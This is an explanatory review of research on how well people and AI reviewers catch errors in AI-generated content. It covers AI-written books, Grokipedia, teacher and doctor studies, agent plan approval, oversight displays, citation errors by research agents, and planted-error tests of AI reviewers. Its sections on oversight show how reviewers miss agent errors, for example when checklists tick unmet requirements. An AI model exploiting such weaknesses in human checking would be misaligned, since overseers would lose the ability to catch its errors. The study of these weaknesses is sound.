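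Accusations are more convincing when several customers independently report something concrete. Some customers who bought gardening books complained of AI-generated pictures or of an author who didn't seem to exist, and one wrote that a herbal guide showed photographs of the wrong plants. Customers can catch that last error only if they already know the plant, so those who need the guide more are less likely to notice it.

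Other buyers may never see these warnings. The book with the most accusations, a guide to making money with ChatGPT, averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 ratings and reviews, even though half of its most prominent critical reviews said an AI had written it. Dibia found no sign that accused books ranked lower on the bestseller lists. When neither the author nor the publisher checks a book, the checking is left to customers who have already paid for it, and the seller has little financial reason to act on what they find.

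### Grokipedia

An AI-written encyclopedia can be too large for its owner to read. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles from its language model, Grok. At ten minutes per article, one person working full time would need about 74 years to read them all, not counting time to check sources. The only check visible to readers was a notice on the articles saying that Grok, which had supplied the text, had also fact-checked it.

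Some of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, so they started from text that human volunteers had already argued over. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). They found that much of Grokipedia was highly derivative, including articles that did not credit Wikipedia, and that its articles were much longer. It also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

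Musk presented Grokipedia as a remedy for Wikipedia's political bias, so defenders could object to using Wikipedia's ratings as the standard. Triedman and Mantzarlis partly answered this objection by also using quality ratings from outside scholars, which gave a similar result. Citing a bad source can be legitimate, for example in an article about that source. The comparison shows that Grok was less selective about its sources than Wikipedia's volunteers are, but it doesn't measure how many of Grokipedia's sentences are false.

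The two encyclopedias also handle corrections differently. On Wikipedia, a reader can usually fix an error directly, and anyone can see who changed what and dispute it. Grokipedia's readers could at first only report errors, but later they could suggest edits for Grok to accept or reject. This is faster than waiting for a volunteer and may work well for a wrong date if Grok opens the source the reader supplies. It is less promising when Grok has misunderstood a subject, because the system that made the mistake also decides whether to accept the correction.

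Outsiders could measure how well this works by collecting factual corrections that Wikipedia's editors have accepted, finding the same errors in Grokipedia's adapted articles, and submitting the corrections there. The share that Grok accepted would be a fair first estimate of how often a reader who is right can get an article changed. It would not cover errors that no reader has noticed, and many of Grokipedia's hundreds of thousands of articles have probably had hardly any readers.

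## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Software can count invented references, but most other errors are found only when someone notices them. Published cases therefore can't show what share of errors reviewers miss. To measure that, researchers have to give reviewers outputs that the researchers know are wrong. In these experiments, reviewers accepted many wrong answers, sometimes when the right one was easy to work out. It's less clear how much of this was due to AI.

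### Teachers and a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work each. The work was a five-part exercise, shown beside a list that marked each part as correct or incorrect. It came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Half the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and the other half saw work with one correct part, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told others that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered their own grade.

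A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. The averages after review were:

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Supposed source | Average distance from the fair grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | Colleague | 1.38 |
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | AI | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | Colleague | 1.93 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | AI | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and training, the researchers estimate that the AI label widened the remaining gap for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

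Most of the gap had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still left almost half of the three-point error in place, although they could have calculated the right grade from the list beside the work. They did worse on lenient grades, leaving about 60 percent of the error in place, perhaps because many teachers are reluctant to give anyone a 2. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one researcher's university, correctly notes that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the source.

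The estimate for lenient grades is also imprecise. The AI label could have narrowed the gap by as much as 0.6 points or widened it by as much as 0.4, so its effect may have been as large as the one for harsh grades. However, in an analysis of both groups together, the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for most of the label's effect on harsh grades. But the teachers gave those ratings after entering their own grade, so someone who had kept the 5 may have rated the grader highly to justify it. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the finding that teachers on average rated the AI less favourably than a colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading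 mistakes*, that "distrust didn’t make them more vigilant". Employers who ask staff whether they trust AI may therefore be wrong to take a sceptical answer as evidence of careful checking.

The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The university's summary emphasizes this, but the paper advises caution because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. No real student's grade depended on the outcome, and the reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity. In ordinary marking, teachers have more at stake but aren't given a list of which answers are right.

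Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, so a warning that people trust AI too much would have made them perform worse. They also treated the AI's findings as independent of their own, although agreement between two readers of the same scan is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate tests.

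### Doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Davis in July and August 2024, in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing data for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words in these notes and left 143 of them (14.9 percent) unchanged.

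The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They had no concerns about 68 percent, but judged that 5.3 percent contained an error that could have caused serious harm. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another listed diabetes for a patient who did not have it. Omissions were the most common problem, occurring in 18 percent of drafts, while 11.5 percent contained something nobody had said.

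In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) argues that a scribe that is right 95 percent of the time "invites you to glide", and takes the editing figures as a sign of this. They might be, but doctors could also have left notes unedited because they were correct. Since 68 percent of the rated drafts needed no correction and doctors left only 15 percent untouched, all 143 unedited notes could have been correct. If the doctors had signed them without reading them, and serious errors were as common as in the rated drafts, about eight of the 143 would have contained one. Taylor and colleagues did not compare the edits with the errors in each note, so their data are consistent with either case or a mix of the two.

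A doctor can edit a note without checking all of it, for example by rewording the first paragraph and missing a wrong dose in the last. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the trial gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34 percent of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors changed about 8 percent, although they had found faults in some of their drafts. Much of the editing must therefore have been for style or completeness, so the share of words changed is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read.

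The 5.3 percent figure is uncertain too. It includes only errors that the doctors noticed, typically about four hours after the visit and without a recording to check against. The doctors had volunteered for the trial, and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports how doctors edited 248 AI-drafted notes. They added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. In total, they added about eight times as many words as they removed. Either the drafts contained few false statements, or the doctors were better at filling gaps than at spotting falsehoods.

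That would be a surprising strength, because *For the record*, a review of research on such tools, reports that reviewers usually find omissions especially hard to notice. But the doctor was in the room during the visit and can check the draft against memory, which a manager reading the bus report can't do.

Human review can work well in medicine. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech-recognition software from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Speech-recognition errors are often misheard words, which can make a sentence nonsensical, and reviewers would probably find it harder to catch a fluent sentence about the wrong drug.

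*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that few studies have compared real drafts with the notes doctors finally signed. Even that comparison would not show whether anyone had read the drafts that were signed unchanged. A hospital could record how long each note stayed open, but a doctor may leave a note open while taking a phone call. Comparing a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits would be better, because it would show how many errors remained whether or not the doctors had read the notes.

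### Finished-looking documents

A tidy report may discourage questions because it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for this effect in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI system, during one week in January. In about one in eight, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an app. People gave fuller instructions in those conversations. For instance, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

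These differences are observational, and Anthropic offers several explanations. Polish may make people less critical. But someone who asks for a web page has fewer facts to check than someone who asks a legal question, and people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague after leaving the chat. In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, a follow-up with 129 people, participants usually checked the output by comparing it with something outside the conversation. Much of that checking would not have appeared in the chats Anthropic counted.

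The sample also excluded conversations with a single exchange, so it left out people who asked for a report, copied the first draft and closed the window. They are the most obvious candidates for overreliance. In the follow-up, people said the biggest barrier to checking was their lack of expertise in the subject. If so, urging them to be more critical of polished documents may not help much, because they wouldn't know what to criticise.

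An older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gives better evidence about cause because it compared consultants who had an AI model with a control group who did not. On tasks the model handled well, the consultants who used it were 25 percent faster. The researchers also included a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that they had chosen because the model handled it badly. The AI users were faster on that task too, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

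The model was GPT-4, released in 2023, and current systems might well solve that task. The result still matters because the consultants evidently could not tell from the look of the task or the answer that the model had failed. Lijo cautions that the published data do not show why. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or judged that an answer in an experiment wasn't worth much checking. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying how much depended on the answer, or by telling some participants how often the model got such tasks wrong.

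### Approving a plan

Some AI agents show the user a plan before acting, so that the user can correct any mistakes first. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5 planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging money and booking a flight. Three of its plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent took it, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

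On the flawed plans, only 3 to 27 percent of participants had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the group. Nearly all the others trusted a plan they should have doubted. On the sound plans, 75 to 97 percent had calibrated trust. Letting participants edit the plans had no consistent effect on trust.

In the money exchange example, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent turned each step into a single action, so it carried out only one of them. The tutorial had explained this rule to participants, but only 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit the plan ended up with the right result, and nobody in the other groups did.

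Editing also made sound plans worse. The three sound plans started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. When the agent set a series of alarms without supervision, it succeeded 95 percent of the time with its own plan and 75 percent of the time with plans that people had been able to edit. As AI systems get better at planning, more of their plans will be sound, so unnecessary edits could come to matter more than missed flaws.

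The trust figures overstate how miscalibrated participants were. He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a plan to produce a correct outcome, but scored their answers against an expert rating of the plan. The plan for paying a credit card bill was rated 3 out of 5, yet the agent, working alone, produced the right result from it 78 percent of the time. Someone who trusted that plan did so reasonably but was still counted as miscalibrated.

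The agent could also fail after writing a perfect plan. For a trip to Japan, it wrote a sound plan but then usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 6 percent of the time without supervision and 23 percent of the time when people could correct its actions. Similarly, a manager who approves a good outline for a report has learned little about whether the finished report follows it correctly.

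### Do better displays help?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review an agent's work after it has finished. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed websites to answer questions and kept a log of its actions, with screenshots.

In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

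The log contained the evidence but was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in the second study. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, the second was a written answer with links to the relevant screenshots, and the third was a checklist of the answer's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked evidence and 65 percent with the checklist. Each display came with different questions, so the order may partly reflect how difficult the questions were. The checklist also took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per answer.

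People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Others pointed to the evidence, and one wrote that the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. A well-referenced but incomplete report can look the same way to its reader. O'Brien and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that similarly found explanations could make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right.

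For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that combined the checklist with the full log and linked each checklist item to its evidence. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the old display and four with the new one. They were right 73 percent of the time with the old display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48 per display. The averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors, and the difference came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

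Participants who caught an error took about 15 percent less time with the new display. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale). With 12 participants, both differences are uncertain, and the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it wasn't. They did this on purpose, because a real product would have to build its checklist from the same log. An AI-written bus report could likewise have a tick beside "all purchase costs included", which would make the missing cost harder to notice.

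Warnings about uncertainty only help if they point at the errors. According to O'Brien and colleagues, cues that flag likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them. But in one study, highlighting code based on the probability the model gave each piece did not change what people did. That may be because a model can give a low probability to correct code when there are two good ways to write it, and a high probability to a mistake. A plain statement of what the agent failed to find looks more promising. Participants in the display studies liked seeing it, and if a note had said that the child's ticket price was an estimate, all six people doing the aquarium task would have known what to check.

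There is better evidence for asking people to work on a problem before they see the AI's answer. O'Brien and colleagues report that this reduces overreliance but takes more effort. The extra effort matters because, as Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) note in *Usable Is Not Enough*, people rate such designs less favourably than easier ones, so a company that sells AI tools has a reason to leave them out.

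Before opening a 100-page report on switching to electric buses, a manager could spend ten minutes listing what the switch involves and guessing the cost. A full answer would mean more or less writing the report, but someone who had listed "charging at the depot" would be more likely to notice that the report never mentions the grid. This is a guess from experiments on much smaller tasks, but it would be easy to try.

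A simpler remedy is to make people click "approve" before the AI system continues. Islam and colleagues built a tool for writing literature reviews that requires the user to approve the search, the selection of papers and the final report. Sixty-three people tried it for about 15 minutes. Afterwards, 35 percent reported high trust in the AI's summaries without further human checking. This was a self-reported attitude, so some of them may still have checked carefully. But 15 minutes is not enough to read even a few papers, and users could still approve a literature review in that time, so requiring a click does not ensure more than a nominal review.

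### From one answer to a hundred pages

No one in these experiments had to review a 100-page document. The teachers looked at five marked answers, and participants in the last display study spent just under four minutes on each answer. At that pace, checking 300 claims in a long report would take about 19 hours. A reviewer who missed errors as often as those participants did would still leave almost half of the errors in the report.

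Some studies have longer sessions. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), an experiment on correcting AI plans, sessions lasted from 70 to 171 minutes. But each session included a demonstration, a practice task, four separate problems and two surveys, so participants started afresh several times. No experiment described here tests whether readers can remember an assumption from page 12 of a report when they need it on page 80.

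Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. Every teacher saw a wrong grade, and half the answers in the last display study were wrong. In a good AI-written report, perhaps one claim in 200 is wrong, and a reader who has confirmed the first 50 may reasonably stop checking. Reviewers of long reports could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers did in these experiments.

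The measured catch rates could also be too low. Professionals who are responsible for a decision have more reason to check than volunteers do, and they can take several days, divide the work among colleagues or ask the author questions. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could plant the same ten errors in a short report and a long one, give reviewers the same time per page, and count how many errors they catch.

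Many participants in the last display study checked the agent's work by redoing the task themselves in a browser. The researchers suspect this is one reason the new display made so little difference to accuracy. Redoing a search for a ticket price takes a few minutes, but few managers could redo a 100-page report.

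## Research reports written by AI agents, and AI tools that check them

A *research agent* is an AI system that searches for sources and writes a cited report from them. A manager at a bus company can ask one whether to switch to electric buses and get a long report within minutes, with links to the pages it used. The links should make the report easier to check, but there can be many of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found an average of 113 web addresses per question in the reports of Google's agent.

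### How an agent produces a cited report

According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the simplest research agent can search the web, open a page, or stop. Once it stops, it writes the report from what it has collected. Larger systems divide this work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three leading open-source systems of this kind. Typically, one agent plans the report, searcher agents find and condense pages, and researcher agents combine the results into notes. An *orchestrator* then assembles the final report with its citations.

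Errors can enter at every step, starting with the plan. If the outline for the bus report has no section on the depot's grid connection, the agent may never research it. One of the three systems, MS-Agent, writes its plan before it searches for anything, so it can't use sources to find missing topics at that stage.

A good plan can still lead to a one-sided search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how finding a document that supports one answer early on can lead an agent to run similar searches, open more pages that agree, and stop before it finds the counterevidence. The agent may then summarise every page correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

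When pages disagree, the agent has to decide which to rely on. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this by adding one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer, while keeping the truthful records. Agents that could work out the answer from the records became much less reliable when the document was added. On the open web, a bus maker's press release could have the same effect.

Writing introduces further errors, because each agent passes on a condensed version of what it received. Hirsch and colleagues, who compare this to a game of telephone, sampled sentences from each step and used a language model to test whether each one followed from that agent's input and kept its citations. Condensing a single page caused relatively few mistakes, in 1 to 15 percent of the samples. But when Nvidia's system, AI-Q, summarised all the pages from a search together, the rate was 62 percent. In the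 notes written by its researcher agents, the rate was 71 percent, and most of those mistakes were statements that the input did not support.

Hirsch and colleagues attributed 85 percent of the citation errors in AI-Q's finished reports to the orchestrator. About three in ten of all the errors were unsupported statements, and most of the others were statements with missing or incomplete citations. The 85 percent figure probably understates the faults in earlier steps, because the tracing starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator drops its citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

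When AI-Q's orchestrator was told not to use uncited information, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent. Each figure has a standard error of more than three percentage points, so some or all of the gain could be due to chance.

Tracing an error to its origin also requires a log of what each agent received, and outsiders often don't have one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of them, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

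### Whether the source exists

Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents from 2025. They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy. Between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses met this definition, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed. Zhao and colleagues estimated a much lower rate, a fraction of a percent, for references in PubMed Central.

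Research agents invented 10.7 percent of their web addresses, compared with 4.8 percent for models that ran a simpler web search. Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3 percent of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight models that used simpler search, so the overall difference doesn't show that agents are generally worse.

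Asking an AI tool for more references may also lead it to invent some. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of searches in cardiology, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten, all of them after the eleventh reference.

Dead links are the easiest of these problems to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, the share of links confirmed dead fell from between 5 and 16 percent to below 1 percent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, often because websites block automated visits, but when the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, most worked. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

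### Whether the source supports the sentence

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the consulting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and used another model to compare the claims with the cited pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Checking for broken links, as an official did with Deloitte's welfare report, would have found few problems in these reports.

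The test was strict. It counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. If several sentences came before a single citation, the test applied that citation to all of them, even if it was meant for only some. Many of the unsupported claims may therefore be true, but the reader can't confirm them from the source provided.

As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other actions from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. The way the test assigned citations could also explain part of the fall, if longer searches led to longer passages with one citation at the end.

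An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025), found similar rates. It tested several public AI systems with 303 questions and found that between 40 and 80 percent of citations were accurate, depending on the research agent. Perplexity's agent scored 58 percent, but it gave at most one citation for every five statements, and the sources it listed did not support 97.5 percent of its relevant statements. A reader who checked only the citations would therefore have judged the report far too favorably.

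Newer agents may well do better, but by these figures, a report with 100 citations would have at least 20 that do not fully support the sentences they are attached to, even if every link worked.

### What the report leaves out

The measure in *DeepTRACE* closest to missing counterevidence is how often answers are one-sided. It uses 168 questions on contested subjects, many of them phrased to favour one side, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against. The research agents gave one-sided answers to between 55 and 95 percent of these questions.

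This shows that agents often follow the slant of the question, which matters when a manager asks why the company should go electric instead of whether it should. But the test measures omission only roughly, because an answer with a single token objection would pass, and a one-sided answer may be fair where the evidence is one-sided.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure coverage instead in *DRBench Pro*. They turned networks of linked Wikipedia articles into 144 research questions, each with about 300 facts that a report could include, and hid the facts from the agents. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57 percent on a combined measure of breadth and depth. A perfect score would not be a sensible goal, because a good report leaves out most of what its author could have included. Huang and colleagues also count any missing fact, whether or not it would change the conclusion.

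Medical reviews provide a better standard, because researchers try to find every relevant study. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, the best general-purpose model found 13 of the 18 studies on the experts' list and cited one that did not exist. If the treatment failed in the five missing studies, a review of the other 13 will recommend a treatment that may not work.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* points out that the report alone doesn't show whether the agent never came across the contrary evidence, saw it but did not open it, or stopped searching too early. The manager would need the search log to find out. Without one, the manager could ask a second agent for the best evidence against buying electric buses and see which of the second agent's sources are missing from the first report.

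### Checking claim by claim

Audits of this size usually check their thousands of sentences with a method based on FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to score short biographies written by language models. A program splits the text into small claims, retrieves evidence for each, and checks whether the evidence supports it. The score is the share of claims that are supported.

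Suppose the bus report says that a neighbouring city cut its maintenance costs by 30 percent by replacing 40 diesel buses in 2023. The program might extract three claims: the city replaced 40 diesel buses, it did so in 2023, and its maintenance costs fell by 30 percent. It could then find the city's annual report and confirm all three. But the sentence also claims that the new buses caused the saving, and the program may lose that claim when it splits the sentence. If the city also closed its oldest depot that year, the sentence could be wrong even though every extracted claim is right.

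The score also does not count omissions, as Huang and colleagues point out. An agent could raise its score by leaving out every claim that is hard to support.

The judge in the last step is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes too. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, the automatic method chose from six labels and matched human annotators on 76 percent of 50 sentences. Agreement would probably have been higher if the only choices were yes and no.

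AI judges agree much less about a report's reasoning than about what it covers. *RubricAtlas* (2026) compared two judges on the same reports, using a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement. Their agreement was 0.71 on whether a report contained the expected analyses, but the median was only 0.16 on whether it broke particular rules about facts, evidence and reasoning. At least one judge must therefore have been wrong about many of the arguments. Checking individual claims helps find misrepresented sources and wrong figures, but someone still has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

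Agents could make their reports easier to check by recording the evidence as they write. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should link every key claim to specific supporting evidence and show where sources contradict each other.

### Confidence scores

If an agent marked the doubtful parts of its report, readers would know where to start checking. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent that tries to do this. It divides a topic into sections and each section into smaller questions. For each question, it alternates between thinking, searching and reading, and updates a confidence score as it goes. The score comes from a part of the model trained to estimate how well the evidence so far supports the current answer.

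In one of their examples, the agent was looking up the principles of the investor Duan Yongping. A search returned a sentence listing three of them, and the agent's confidence was 3. When it opened the page that sentence came from, its confidence rose to 8, even though it got only the same sentence again.

Yuan and colleagues tested the scores on questions with known answers, using a measure called *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

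error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |share correctᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. If the agent gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 0.20. A perfectly calibrated system would score 0.

On a normalised version of this measure, the agent scored 0.34. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.36, and GPT-4o scored 0.39. The improvement is small, and all three scores are far from 0.

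Confidence scores may not be useful even if they are perfectly calibrated. A system that is right 60 percent of the time can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 60 percent, but readers can't use those scores to decide which answers to check. The scores help with that only if wrong claims receive lower scores than right ones.

Yuan and colleagues did not test the scores on whole reports. They had the reports graded for qualities such as comprehensiveness and readability, and their agent ranked in the middle. They also write that their method increases user trust, but their experiments involved no users. If the scores are unreliable, more trust would be a drawback. A direct test would have experts check 50 high-scoring and 50 low-scoring claims without seeing the scores, then compare the error rates.

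### Planting errors to test AI reviewers

An *AI reviewer* is an AI system used to find errors in a document. To measure how many it misses, researchers use *planted-error tests*, in which they insert known errors and count how many it catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, published in November, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several language models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting important passages. Some of the results were:

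| AI reviewer | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration, which means recording the analysis plan before collecting data, and about having reported every measure. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

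Language models have trouble identifying missing passages even when they have the original text to compare with. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at this task. A checklist might help, since asking whether a paper reports all its measures is a much narrower task than asking what is wrong with it. But it would help only with omissions that somebody had thought to list.

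Litvak did not measure false positives, comments that report an error where there is none. No one verified all 100 planted errors by hand, so a few may not be real errors. Gaps of a few points between systems mean little. The companies have released newer models since Litvak ran the tests between March and June.

A second benchmark from November 2026 covers part of this gap. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) injected 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They also gave the AI reviewers clean copies and reported false-positive rates below 10 percent for most systems. However, they counted only clear claims of error and excluded tentative or ambiguous comments, which an author would still have to read.

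Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, caught the most astrophysics errors, at 71 percent. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught the most machine learning errors, at 81 percent. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 61 percent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 percent.

Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 47 percent of the false statements about cited work in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models already had better knowledge of that literature. An AI reviewer should therefore be given the sources when a report covers a specialised subject, although Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors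 with the papers available.

All these errors were ones that a reviewer could point to in the text, so the benchmark reveals little about omissions.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured false flags and missed errors for a checker based on GPT-5. One model looks for objective errors such as wrong formulas, and a second removes flags that look mistaken. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags the checker raised in 60 published AI papers, so its *precision*, the share of flags that were right, was 83.2 percent. It caught 60 percent of 90 planted errors, a measure called *recall*.

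The precision figure may be a little high, because the reviewers had built the checker themselves and chose only papers in which it had flagged something potentially serious. The 60 percent isn't directly comparable with Litvak's 71 percent, because the designers of a planted-error test can make it as easy or hard as they like. None of the three studies comes close to showing that a document is free of errors if an AI reviewer finds none.

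### When a second reviewer helps

If two AI reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9 percent of errors (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer won't catch any that the first missed.

Litvak's results fall between these extremes. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling different systems raised the total from 71 to 93 out of 100. But if the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would probably have found all 100. They all missed the same seven, so they must share some weaknesses. A twelfth similar system would probably not have found the missing preregistration statement either.

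The same problem arises when a model reviews its own report, so a model from another company is a better choice.

### Too many flags

Pooling the systems' reviews also gives an author more comments to deal with. GPT-5.5 alone made about 51 on each of Litvak's papers, of which roughly seven matched a planted error. The other 44 may include real flaws in the original papers, matters of taste and mistakes by the model, in unknown proportions. At three minutes per comment, an author would need two and a half hours to deal with all 51, which is longer than the manager would need to read the whole 60-page bus report. All eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, but without a way to merge them, an author would need about 18 hours per paper to deal with them all.

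The review itself costs 30 cents, so it's tempting to order one and then skim the result. That would be another nominal review.

A shorter list of comments is easier to use but leaves out some real errors. Keeping only the comments that two systems agree on would remove many false ones, but it would also remove every error that only one system caught, and catching those errors is the reason for using several systems. The checker by Bianchi and colleagues filters its own flags and raised about five per paper. It also marks the flags it considers serious. Human reviewers thought 86 of the 263 confirmed errors were potentially serious, and the checker had marked 62 of these. An author who read only the marked flags would save a lot of time but miss the other 24.

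An AI could also apply the corrections, which would remove the need for a person to read the report, but some corrections would be wrong. Bianchi and colleagues' checker proposed a correct fix for only about three-quarters of the errors it identified, and an automatic correction based on a false flag would add an error to a correct passage.

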